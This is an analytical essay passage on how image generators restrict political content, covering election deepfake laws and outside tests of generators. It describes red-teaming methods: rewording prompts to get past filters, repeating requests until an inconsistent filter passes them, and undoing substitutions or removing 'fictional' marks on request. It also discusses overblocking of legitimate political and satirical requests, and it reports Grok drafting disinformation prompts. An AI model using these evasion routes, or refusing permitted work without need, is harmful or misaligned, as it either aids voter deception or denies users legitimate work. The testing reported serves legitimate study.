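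Roberts argues that much of censorship's effect comes from friction, because most people are busy and only mildly curious, and don't bother to get round a block even when they could. Friction works best when people hardly notice it. When China suddenly blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, many users who wanted their photographs back installed software to evade the block, which also gave them access to Twitter and Facebook.

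A generator that refuses a prompt mostly creates friction. The user can reword the request, try another product or draw the picture by hand, but many will give up. Baidu's change from "Sensitive words found" to a vague message about rules fits the theory well. The first message shows that a censor is at work and encourages people to look for the word, while the second could mean almost anything.

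The suspension rules also make users somewhat afraid to try forbidden prompts. Someone who knows that a few such prompts in one day may get their account suspended, and that Article 14 requires the company to keep records and report illegal use, may never ask for the yellow bear. Midjourney's "abuse alert" had a slightly similar effect, but Midjourney could only close an account, while Chinese users also have to consider the police.

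State-aligned framing, which Yang and colleagues found increasing in Qwen, is closer to flooding, since the user gets an acceptable answer in place of the one they wanted. An image generator would do the equivalent if it turned a request for a protest into a cheerful festival crowd without explanation. No published test has found a Chinese generator doing this. The nearest documented case is OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which drew strangers when users asked for Joe Biden.

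## Election deepfake laws and the courts that review them

Election deepfake laws in democracies mostly apply when somebody publishes a fake that could mislead voters, whereas developers in China must stop forbidden pictures before anyone sees them. The deepfake laws usually define deception more narrowly than filters and benchmarks define "political" content, and people can challenge the definitions in court. American judges have ruled against such laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, while South Korea enforces a much stricter ban.

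### California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advert for Kamala Harris on YouTube. An AI imitation of her voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the video should be illegal, and on September 17 he signed two bills, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

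The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) applied to people who distribute "materially deceptive" election material, meaning digitally created or altered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It covered only distributors who acted with "malice", which it defined as knowing that the content was false or recklessly ignoring whether it was true. Satirists always know that their scenes are invented, so this requirement gave them very little protection.

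A false picture of a candidate also had to be reasonably likely to hurt a candidate's reputation or chances, and one of an election official, a ballot or a voting machine had to be reasonably likely to undermine confidence in the result. OpenAI's 2022 definition had covered a realistic fake photograph of ballots in a skip, a protest scene in a textbook and an honest campaign poster, but only the first could break this law.

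The ban began 120 days before an election and, for pictures of election officials and equipment, lasted until 60 days after it. The bill referred to "any election in California", and the state holds many local and special elections, so on a literal reading the ban would rarely have lapsed.

AB 2839 allowed satire only with a notice that the image, audio or video "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The notice had to be no smaller than any other text in the picture, and in a video it had to stay on screen throughout. In *FIRE statement on California's 'deceptive media' law*, Aaron Terr of the free speech group FIRE compared this to making a comedian announce every joke. Candidates, campaign committees, election officials and anyone who saw an unlawful fake could sue whoever had distributed it. A court would then decide, and the person suing needed clear and convincing evidence.

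AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. Once a user reported a fake, the platform had to reply within 36 hours and remove or label the post within 72. The bill defined deceptive content in nearly the same way as AB 2839, but exempted satire even without a notice. Common Cause, which supported the bill, argued that it did not cover obviously fake, jokey or cartoonish material. The bill did not define satire, so a platform's staff would have had to judge what counted as satire within 72 hours.

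### Two laws, two legal grounds

John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 first, on August 5, because it violated Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 forbids courts and states to treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and AB 2655 would have let candidates and officials sue a platform for leaving a user's post up. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on that ground alone. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any online service, so Mendez did not have to decide whether it also violated free speech.

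California has appealed, and both sides filed briefs in early 2026 with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The state argues that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice. X Corp. replies in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) that somebody still has to decide which posts fit the definition. X is an interested party, but it has the stronger argument here. Mendez had found that at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections alone, and X carries roughly 170 billion posts a year.

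X used Eliot Higgins's fake pictures of Trump being arrested as one of its examples. It asked whether they would have harmed Trump's prospects and whether they were satire, and argued that a cautious platform would simply remove or label them. X also pointed out that people could sue for "censoring too little, but not for censoring too much".

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its free-speech ruling on AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* on August 29, 2025. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Under this test, the state must have a compelling reason for the restriction and use the least restrictive means available.

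Mendez agreed with California that political deepfakes put elections at risk. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters had received robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote. But he thought the state had resorted to censorship before trying anything milder. It could have limited the law to fakes that actually obstruct or intimidate voters, or to false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also have let only the injured candidate sue. Mendez objected that AB 2839 instead allowed almost anyone to act as a "censorship czar".

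He also found that the law favoured some views over others. It banned fakes that damaged a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, and candidates could fake pictures of themselves if they attached a notice.

Mendez also rejected the satire notice, writing that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". The law covered Kohls's videos because they had fooled some viewers, and in many cases a notice of the required size would have filled the whole screen.

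Mendez's last objection was that the law was too vague, because whether a fake hurts a candidate depends on who sees it. A fake video of a candidate promising open borders might please that candidate's supporters and repel everyone else. When Mendez asked whether the Harris parody broke the law, California's lawyer would not take a position.

The vagueness argument seems to me the strongest because it applies to any rule that depends on predicting voters' reactions. The argument about alternatives is only partly convincing. A law against false polling dates would be much narrower and would still stop some of the worst fakes. But Mendez also relied on evidence that Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, and the chatbot Grok could correct fakes at scale, which is little help when a fake appears the night before a vote.

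The ruling also leaves legislators with a drafting problem. Requiring likely harm to a candidate exempts harmless fakes, but in AB 2839 it also made the law vague and one-sided. Removing the requirement would make the law more neutral but extend it to more speech.

Mendez barred California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs, but not against anyone else. A bill described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would repair the law by widening the satire exception and narrowing the right to sue.

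### The same parody in Minnesota

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It defines a deepfake as something so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. A 2024 amendment extended the ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting starts. State and local candidates who break the law forfeit their nomination or office.

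Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for it and had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. On February 9, 2026, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the law in *Kohls v. Ellison*. They held that Kohls could not sue, because a video labelled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson could sue, since someone might believe the video without the label, but she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for emergency relief. The judges did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

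So the same video was lawful when Kohls posted it with a label and arguably criminal when Franson posted it without one. An image generator's developer never sees that label. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) asked the full appeals court in March to rehear the case. They noted that the word "parody" was in the title, not in the video itself, and that the statute contains no exception for labels. I think they are right that the judges' reading makes the law milder than its text, but it helps satirists who are willing to label their work.

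X Corp. brought its own case, and in July 2025 the court paused its constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let its Section 230 claim continue, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, reports that a judge then denied X's request for an early ruling in its favor because the company had not shown that the law could harm it. FindLaw explains that users who spread political fakes may face charges, but X probably would not. A developer whose product only made the picture would be even further removed from spreading it, which is the act the law punishes.

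### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's law was narrower in one respect, because it covered only advertisements, but a court still struck it down on January 30, 2026. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also sued California, brought the case. The law banned recklessly distributing deceptive media in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

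In Montana, three people complained to the state's election regulator about AI-made campaign leaflets from a committee run by a former legislator, Dan Bartel. Bartel needed lawyers and a federal lawsuit to defend the leaflets. The day before a hearing in August 2026, the regulator concluded that they were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to Bartel's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). In September a federal judge, Susan Watters, still ruled for the committee, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

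### South Korea's 90-day ban

Since January 2024, South Korea's Public Official Election Act has forbidden anyone to make, edit, share or show AI-made media for campaigning in the 90 days before an election if people would find the media hard to tell from reality. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Before that period, campaigners may use such media if they label it.

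In the final 90 days before an election, the ban applies even if the imagery is labeled and the person shown consents. In South Korea's 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign answered voters' questions with an AI double of the candidate. The current law would ban that double during those 90 days, even though Yoon had approved it and everyone knew it was AI. Because the rule also bans flattering and honest uses, nobody has to predict whether a fake will help or hurt a candidate, and the rule avoids Mendez's objections to vagueness and one-sidedness.

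South Korea's National Election Commission acted on 388 deepfake posts before the April 2024 general election and about 10,500 before the June 2025 presidential election. It mostly asked for posts to be removed, and few cases led to prosecution. The roughly 27-fold increase fits the spread of cheap generators, though the commission may also have searched harder. Because the ban covers flattering fakes as well as smears, the totals don't show how many posts were meant to deceive.

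The election deepfake law applies to campaigners, not to the companies whose tools they use. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, separately requires developers to label realistic AI-made output, with a lighter form of notice for creative works.

### India, from one chatbot answer to a rule for toolmakers

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way, but gave a more guarded answer to the same question about Donald Trump. A minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, accused Google of breaking Indian law. On March 1 the government issued an advisory telling platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable or untested AI models to the public. It also told them not to let their models show bias or threaten the integrity of elections.

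The advisory had doubtful legal force, and Chandrasekhar soon said it was not aimed at start-ups. Two weeks later the government withdrew the permission requirement. In between, Google announced it was restricting Gemini's answers about elections in India. The company had already planned such limits for elections around the world, so the advisory was probably not the only cause. But the episode gave other developers a good reason to avoid the subject.

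India's binding rules took effect on February 20, 2026, as amendments to its rules for online intermediaries. They require labels on realistic synthetic media and, where feasible, permanent marks in the file. Platforms must remove unlawful material within three hours of a court order or government notice, down from 36 hours. A platform that fails to comply can lose its legal protection for what users post.

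The amendments also require services that offer tools for making synthetic media to take reasonable technical steps to prevent certain unlawful output, including fakes that misrepresent a real person's words or actions in a way likely to deceive. Of the laws discussed here, this comes closest to specifying which political pictures a developer must refuse. The amendments exempt routine editing and educational material but have no specific exception for satire. A developer in India therefore has to guess from a prompt whether a picture of Modi would deceive people, with less room for error than Midjourney or OpenAI has elsewhere.

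### The European Union asks for a label

The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as media made or altered by AI that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Act does not ban political deepfakes, but it requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, including a campaign office, to disclose that the content is artificial. People acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, such as making one at home for fun, are exempt.

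The European rule is lighter for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The maker must still disclose the fake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A credit under a cartoon might be enough, whereas California's law required a notice in lettering as large as anything else in the picture. Mendez might still object to a compulsory label of any size, but the European rule at least addresses his complaint that a label spoils the joke.

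Developers have a different duty, which is to put marks in their output that software can detect. Both duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted that year left the date for visible labels unchanged but gave developers of generators already on the market until December 2, 2026, to add the hidden marks. National regulators enforce the rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and companies can challenge the fines in court. (Separate European rules cover paid political advertising.)

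The person who made the picture has to label it, but someone who reposts it probably does not. The Portuguese party Chega, which shared the fake picture of Maduro leaving an aircraft, might therefore not have to label it if it copied the picture from elsewhere.

### Why most of these laws don't tell a developer what to refuse

Suppose a user asks for a realistic picture of a council candidate taking an envelope of cash. The legislative findings in AB 2839 mention nearly the same image, a false one of a candidate accepting a bribe. But to apply the law, a court would need to know whether the event happened, whether anyone published the picture, how close the election was, how the picture was labeled and how voters were likely to react. A court in Minnesota would also need to know whether the candidate had consented and what the publisher intended.

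A developer knows hardly any of this when the prompt arrives. A filter could check the date and perhaps recognise a famous face, but it couldn't reliably tell whether an obscure council candidate had really taken a bribe. These laws regulate what people do with a picture, so a prompt filter that copied their definitions would restrict pictures of politicians whether or not anyone used them to deceive voters.

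Lawmakers can regulate toolmakers when the banned content is visible in the image itself. A 2026 Minnesota law lets officials fine companies whose tools create nude images of real people. A federal judge refused to block the law while xAI challenges it, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). A commentator on MPR News (2026) thought Minnesota had a better case than California, whose election law restricted protected political speech. Minnesota's rule is also much easier to build into a filter than California's.

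### How legal risk still reaches developers

A developer may refuse the envelope picture anyway, because it would have to pay for a lawsuit, while other people bear almost all the harm of a refusal. Refusing saves the company money whenever the chance of a legal claim multiplied by the cost of that claim is greater than what the company earns from the request. For example, using invented figures, if a picture earns one cent and a claim costs $100,000, the company saves money by refusing any request with more than a one-in-ten-million chance of leading to a claim. The cost of a claim includes the company's own legal fees, so it can lose money even if it wins every case.

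That sum leaves out the unseen losses that OpenAI's Joanne Jang described and any goodwill the company loses. Competition can push companies to relax their rules, as it probably did with Google in 2025. But a competitor gains little from the occasional political prompt, and it faces the same laws.

Section 230 also gives developers less certain protection than it gives platforms. It shields an online service from claims over information that somebody else provided, but anyone who helped to create the information counts as a provider. A social network that hosts a fake therefore has a strong defence, but a court could decide that the company whose model generated the fake helped to create it. Defamation and privacy claims also remain possible, and Mendez cited them as reasons why California didn't need AB 2839.

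The number of different laws also makes companies more cautious. Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, finds no consensus among the states and no federal rules on AI in elections. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, he warns that campaigns, their suppliers and AI developers face risks from "outdated rules written for other problems". A company with one product for the whole world can track each country's elections and exceptions, or apply something close to the strictest rule everywhere. The second option is cheaper, but it would subject a cartoonist in Ohio to a version of South Korea's ban that no American legislature voted for.

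I have no direct evidence that a model blocked a particular cartoon because of AB 2839 or the Korean ban. Developers seldom explain refusals, and fear of bad publicity would lead them to block much the same requests. Google's restrictions in India are the closest example, but the company had other motives there too.

### Washington's order on "ideological neutrality"

American developers also face pressure to avoid politically biased filters. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a developer broke these terms, the developer may have to pay for removing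 the model.

The order applies to government purchases and doesn't control what a company offers the public. It covers language models, but one of its examples is an AI system that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, a clear reference to the Gemini episode of February 2024. Many image generators now run inside chatbots, so a developer that wants government contracts has a reason to check whether its filter treats Democratic and Republican politicians alike.

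Evenness of that kind would be welcome, but the order's definition of neutrality is not neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology, and the officials who judge compliance work for a president with strong views on the subject. The order's most useful provision for outsiders lets a developer meet part of its requirements by disclosing its model's instructions or test results. The order does not require a generator to depict politicians, so a company worried about both the California and federal governments could refuse to depict any candidate.

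| Law or order | Whom it binds | When it applies | Who judges | Does it tell a developer what to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | People who distribute fakes | 120 days before an election, in some cases until 60 days after | Courts, in civil suits; the state may not enforce it against the plaintiffs who won | No |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | From six months before an election, in some cases until 60 days after | Platforms, then courts; struck down, and the state has appealed | No |
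| Minnesota | People who spread fakes | 90 days before an election or nominating convention, and during absentee voting | Criminal courts | No |
| South Korea's election law | Anyone campaigning | 90 days before an election; labels required earlier | Election commission, then courts | No |
| India's 2026 rules | Platforms and services that make synthetic media | Always | Companies, officials and courts | Partly: fakes of real people that are likely to deceive |
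| EU AI Act | Professional users (labels) and developers (hidden marks) | Always, from August 2026 | National regulators, then courts | No |
| US order of July 2025 | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | During the contract | The purchasing agency | No, but it discourages one-sided refusals |

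## What tests of deployed image generators found

Most election deepfake laws don't tell developers which pictures to refuse, and developers publish little about what their filters do. To find out, outsiders have to send prompts to the products and record the results. Campaigners, academics, journalists and a company that sells data on false claims have done this since 2024. They count different things because they have different concerns, so a product can look safe in one test and unsafe in another.

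### Forty prompts and a day's practice

In February 2024, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) wrote 40 prompts about the coming American presidential election and tried each one on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and DreamStudio, which is from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Half asked for Trump or Biden in a compromising situation, and half asked for scenes that might support a story about election fraud or voter intimidation.

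The researchers first sent every prompt as written. They then spent a day practising ways around the filters, reworded each prompt up to five times, and kept the best picture. A run counted as a failure if either round produced a picture that matched the request and that at least two of the three judges found realistic and misleading. The products failed in 41% of the 160 runs. The counts below are calculated from CCDH's percentages.

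| Failures | Candidates (20 prompts) | Voting (20 prompts) | All 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 13 | 13 | 65% |
| Image Creator | 0 | 15 | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 6 | 8 | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0 | 11 | 28% |

ChatGPT and Image Creator blocked every picture of the candidates but allowed most of the voting scenes, which is consistent with filters that detect politicians.

ChatGPT produced no realistic pictures in the first round, so all 11 of its failures came after rewording. Its 28% failure rate shows what a determined person could get in several attempts, but is a poor guide to what someone would get from a single request. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but many of its pictures contained visible mistakes, which kept its failure rate well below Midjourney's. The test measured image quality as well as rules, so a product could do worse on a repeat test just because its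 image quality had improved.

Some of the voting prompts described things that happen at real elections, such as a long queue or a closed polling station. CCDH counted a convincing picture of either as a failure, although a teacher or a newspaper might want one for an honest purpose. The group campaigns against disinformation, and it ended its report by asking for stronger safeguards and new laws. It did not count legitimate requests that the products refused.

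On January 30, 2024, the researchers also found OpenAI's 2022 definition of political content, which mentions politicians, ballot boxes and protests, on a help page for DALL·E 2. OpenAI had merged its content policy into its general usage policies almost a year earlier. The researchers took the definition to be the rule for ChatGPT.

### The same prompts for 18 weeks

For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent the same prompts to three services every week from August 4 to November 30, 2024. Repeating the prompts let them measure whether each company applied its rule the same way from week to week, which a single round of testing can't show.

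The three Princeton researchers wanted requests that people might plausibly make after reading the news, so between May and July they collected headlines from 31 news sites, some reliable and some not. They chose 25 for each of eight politicians: Trump, Vance, Biden, Harris, and four Democrats then in the running to join Harris's ticket (Tim Walz, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear). National outlets had written little about some of these Democrats, so the researchers took headlines about Harris and replaced her name with theirs. They made all 25 of the Walz headlines this way.

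The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn each headline into a request for a photograph, then to write a second version with the same meaning but different wording, for a total of 400 prompts. Every week they sent all the prompts to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core, and StarryAI, a less-studied art service that runs a modified open-weight model.

| | OpenAI | Stability AI | StarryAI |
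|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Blocked | 1,227 (17.04%) | 1,063 (14.76%) | 0 |
| Weekly pattern | Mostly 15–20% | Almost none, then about 64% around the election | None |
| Removed politicians' names | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Treated both wordings alike | 80% of the time | 99% | 100% |

OpenAI and Stability AI had similar totals, but users would have had quite different experiences with the two services. OpenAI rewrote the prompts it didn't block, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. Most of those changed JD Vance to an unspecified man with the first name Vance. The blocking rate alone therefore greatly understates how much OpenAI restricted. Out of every 100 requests, it blocked about 17, passed on about 82 without the name, and left a name in fewer than one.

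The researchers also used software to compare the meaning of the prompts before and after rewriting. The average similarity was at least 0.92 every week, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But this kind of score changes little when a name is removed. A request for Josh Shapiro looking thoughtful would score as almost the same as one for an unnamed man looking thoughtful, even though the user wanted a picture of Shapiro.

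Stability AI blocked almost no prompts until the last week of October, when its block rate jumped to about 64%, roughly 85 times the previous week's. The rate stayed high until two weeks after the election. During the jump, it blocked 96% of prompts about people on the two presidential tickets and 31.5% of other prompts. Its average block rate over the whole study was 14.76%, which was not typical of any week.

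Greene and colleagues found no clear change in Stability AI's policy to explain the jump. Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, a summary from the researchers' school, adds that the company never announced one. There is a decent case for being stricter in the last days of a campaign, when there is little time to correct a fake. Legislators in Minnesota and South Korea made the same judgment, but they wrote the dates into law. A designer who had used Stability AI's service all summer would have discovered the change when requests started failing.

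### One request, two wordings

OpenAI blocked different prompts from week to week, although its overall block rate barely changed over 18 weeks. Among prompts blocked at least once, the most common pattern was to be blocked in only one week, and about 82% were blocked in fewer than half the weeks. This suggests that users would struggle to tell in advance which requests would be blocked.

Only one prompt, based on a headline accusing Harris of staging a coup against Biden, failed every week at OpenAI. Two failed every week at Stability AI. Both were based on stories that mentioned sex, so the company's filter for sexual content probably caught them, regardless of their politics.

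According to Greene and colleagues, when OpenAI blocked one of two paraphrases of a request, it blocked the other only 25% of the time. For Stability AI, the figure was 96%.

Judging by the study's other totals, the 25% is the share of pairs with both wordings blocked, out of the pairs with at least one blocked. OpenAI treated the two wordings the same way in 80% of pairs, so it blocked just one wording in 20 of every 100 pairs. It blocked 17% of all prompts, or about 34 of the 200 prompts in 100 pairs. Twenty of those came from pairs with one wording blocked, and the other 14 made up 7 pairs with both blocked. That leaves 73 pairs with neither blocked, and 7 of the remaining 27 is roughly 25%.

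OpenAI's filter blocked the second wording of a request in 7 of the 17 cases (about 41%) where it had blocked the first. That is well above the 17% rate for a prompt picked at random, so the filter was responding to something in the content. Still, rephrasing a blocked request, with no attempt to disguise it, worked more often than not.

OpenAI's system treated two wordings the same way 80% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. That gives a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of roughly 0.3. UnsafeBench's annotators scored 0.47 on the same measure, even though they were different people judging some very ambiguous pictures. The comparison is loose, but OpenAI's system was rather inconsistent.

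The researchers suspect that prompt rewriting causes the inconsistent refusals. A language model rewrites each request anew, so the checks that follow may receive different text, and perhaps a different image, each time. If they are right, a safeguard that OpenAI added partly to protect public figures also made its refusals harder to understand, because users can't work out the rule from a refusal that might not happen again. Someone trying to evade the rule can simply repeat the request until it goes through.

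Stability AI's users could more easily work out why a prompt was refused. In any given week, the service nearly always treated the two wordings the same way, and after a few refusals in late October most people would have guessed that the candidates' names were the problem. But they couldn't have predicted when the refusals would start. An outside tester would have called the service permissive in mid-October and among the strictest a week later.

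A refusal from one company was also a poor predictor of a refusal from the other. StarryAI blocked no political images. When at least one of the two companies blocked a prompt in a given week, both blocked it only about 10% of the time. This overlap was roughly 3% of all requests, close to the 2.5% expected from two independent filters with the same overall block rates. Some of this reflects Stability AI's long permissive period, but the two companies still agreed on almost nothing about which political images to block.

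OpenAI's 17% does not measure overblocking, because the researchers did not sort their prompts into honest and deceptive ones. Many prompts described ordinary events such as speeches and party dinners, but all of them asked for photographs, and a convincing photograph of Mark Kelly at a dinner he never attended is still a fake. The study also covered only American politicians and three services. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, supported the project, though the results do not reflect well on OpenAI.

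### Fifteen people at a protest

By the autumn of 2025, several developers had loosened their rules. To see how far, the Tow Center asked six tools to show fifteen well-known people, including politicians and technology executives, at the scene of a protest. The request contains two of the three things that OpenAI's 2022 definition named, a politician and a protest, but is not deceptive in itself. Of the tests described here, this comes closest to measuring how products treat a legitimate political request.

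Grok accepted requests for images of every person in the test, and Meta AI declined only those for Taylor Swift. ChatGPT's 4o generator accepted about half, including those for Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Sora, OpenAI's video app, showed a person only if the user tagged a likeness that the person had made available, according to CJR. But Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, used more sophisticated methods to make deepfakes with Sora within a day of its launch.

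OpenAI said in March that ChatGPT would depict adult public figures unless they opted out, but seven months later it refused to depict about half of the people on the list. Several of them may have opted out, the protest setting may have triggered another rule, or the filter may have been stricter than the announcement. Outsiders can't tell which because the opt-out list is secret.

Generators also sometimes accept a request but fail to fulfill it. Grok and Meta AI both tried to draw Zohran Mamdani, who was then running for mayor, but neither produced a good likeness. The "about half" figure is rough because the test covered fifteen people in one scene, and especially because the company's earlier filter had been inconsistent from week to week.

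The Tow Center is part of a journalism school, so it has an interest in readers being able to trust photographs. CJR accordingly treats the permissive tools as the problem and describes the change as a rollback of protections. An artist who makes protest posters might look at the same results and object to Sora's restrictions instead.

### A safer ChatGPT and an 80% failure rate

The Brennan Center for Justice, at New York University, calls itself part think tank and part advocacy group. It campaigns on voting rights and works closely with election officials. In its polling, about 30% of these officials said they had faced threats, abuse or harassment. Its researchers therefore care most about false stories of rigged or stolen elections, and they built their 2026 study around those that recur.

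Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, explained the method in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The team asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for pictures and other media that would seem to prove these stories. Most refused, saying they would be helping to spread disinformation. Grok wrote the prompts and, in at least one run, pointed out that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

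The team then gave prompts of this kind to image generators. All six it tested in the spring produced fakes, including realistic pictures of ballots and a government memo. Norden said each tool made "at least a decent number", often adding unrequested details, such as official seals, that made the results more convincing.

Some tools' refusals were incomplete or inconsistent. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), a researcher at the center describes asking Runway, an image and video tool company, for a scene of someone tampering with postal votes. Runway drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary post. Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked. ChatGPT's slower mode refused to remove a mark saying that a memo was fictional, but its faster mode removed it on request.

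Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal is sometimes better than a substitution that anyone can reverse. Refusals also help honest users, who at least learn that their request was denied.

The researchers repeated the image tests in October, just before the midterm elections. ChatGPT now consistently answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons, and its slower mode refused to produce the memo. Meta AI had got worse by the center's standard. It produced a fake executive order on postal voting, with some garbled text, that it had declined to make in April. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), the other companies except Google had changed little. Google's Gemini made more realistic pictures than in the spring and no longer put a visible watermark on them, although an invisible one remained.

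Part of Gemini's decline therefore reflects labelling rather than what Google allows. Labels matter because the chatbots were very bad at detecting fakes without them. Most classified the center's fake material as authentic, even pictures they had generated themselves, and some attributed the pictures to real photographers.

That same month, a second tester reached a much less favorable conclusion about OpenAI. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the company's new image generator produced pictures advancing false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

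NewsGuard rates news sites and sells services against misinformation, some of them to AI developers. One of its products is a catalogue of false claims, from which it has drawn test prompts. A generator's failure on such a test is good advertising for the catalogue, which helps explain why the company tests new products so often and reports the results in such alarming terms. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, since people have spread the claims used in the tests.

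NewsGuard's earlier tests help put the new figure in context. In *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, Brewster and Rubinson (2024) ranked Grok well behind DALL·E and Midjourney at refusing to create false images about the news. In October 2025, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) also reported a rate of 80% in *OpenAI's Sora*, but for videos. Sora produced videos for 16 of 20 prompts, and with so few prompts the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. Shortly afterwards, NewsGuard gave Google's Nano Banana Pro 30 false claims, and it illustrated all of them at the first attempt. Even allowing for chance, its true rate is unlikely to be much below 90%.

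ChatGPT was the only product that improved in one test, but it failed four times out of five in another. The most likely explanation is that the two groups asked for different things. OpenAI's cartoon rule of October 2026 clearly covers the Brennan Center's prompts about ballots and fraud. A false picture of a candidate taking a bribe has nothing to do with how people vote, so it falls only under OpenAI's general ban on deceptive likenesses, which is much harder to build into a filter.

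CCDH's 2024 results support this reading because they show the same gap in reverse. ChatGPT then produced none of the misleading candidate pictures and 11 of the 20 voting ones. By late 2026 it was apparently drawing the candidates and turning the voting scenes into cartoons. OpenAI had made corresponding changes to its rules, first dropping the block on public figures and then adding the cartoon rule. Whether ChatGPT became "safer" over those years therefore depends on the type of picture.

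The groups may also have tested different models. NewsGuard describes OpenAI's generator as new, while Ahmed distinguishes between ChatGPT's fast and slow modes but not between image models. OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 and Images 2.6 later, and a mid-month change of model could alter test results.

Different scoring standards could widen the gap further. The Brennan Center considers it an improvement when a generator produces a cartoon instead of a realistic fake. A tester who asks only whether the picture advances a false claim would mark the same cartoon as a failure. Both standards are defensible, because a cartoon is poor evidence that an event happened but can still spread the claim that it did.

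On December 4, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) extended the finding to Europe, reporting that ChatGPT's new generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders. This too fits the subject-matter explanation, since a rule about voting scenes would not normally block a newspaper page about a prime minister.

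### The refusals that few testers count

CCDH, the Brennan Center and NewsGuard all wrote prompts meant to deceive and looked for harmful pictures. That method suits their purposes, but a company could get a perfect score on all three tests, as on OpenAI's own safety tests, by refusing every political request. Midjourney moved in that direction when it blocked requests for images of Trump and Biden within days of CCDH's report.

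Ahmed recommends that companies treat election content as a category that needs extra caution. The center's own cases are all fakes that could mislead voters, and few people would object to blocking them. But "election content" is much broader, and includes leaflets on how to fill in a ballot paper and cartoons about a recount. Unless someone defines the term more narrowly, companies that follow the advice will move back towards the political category that OpenAI had in 2022.

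None of the five groups set out to measure how often generators refuse satire. Only the Tow Center came close to testing protest art, and it used just one scene. OpenAI's figures on needless refusals don't separate out political requests either, so there is little data on the losses that Joanne Jang worried about.

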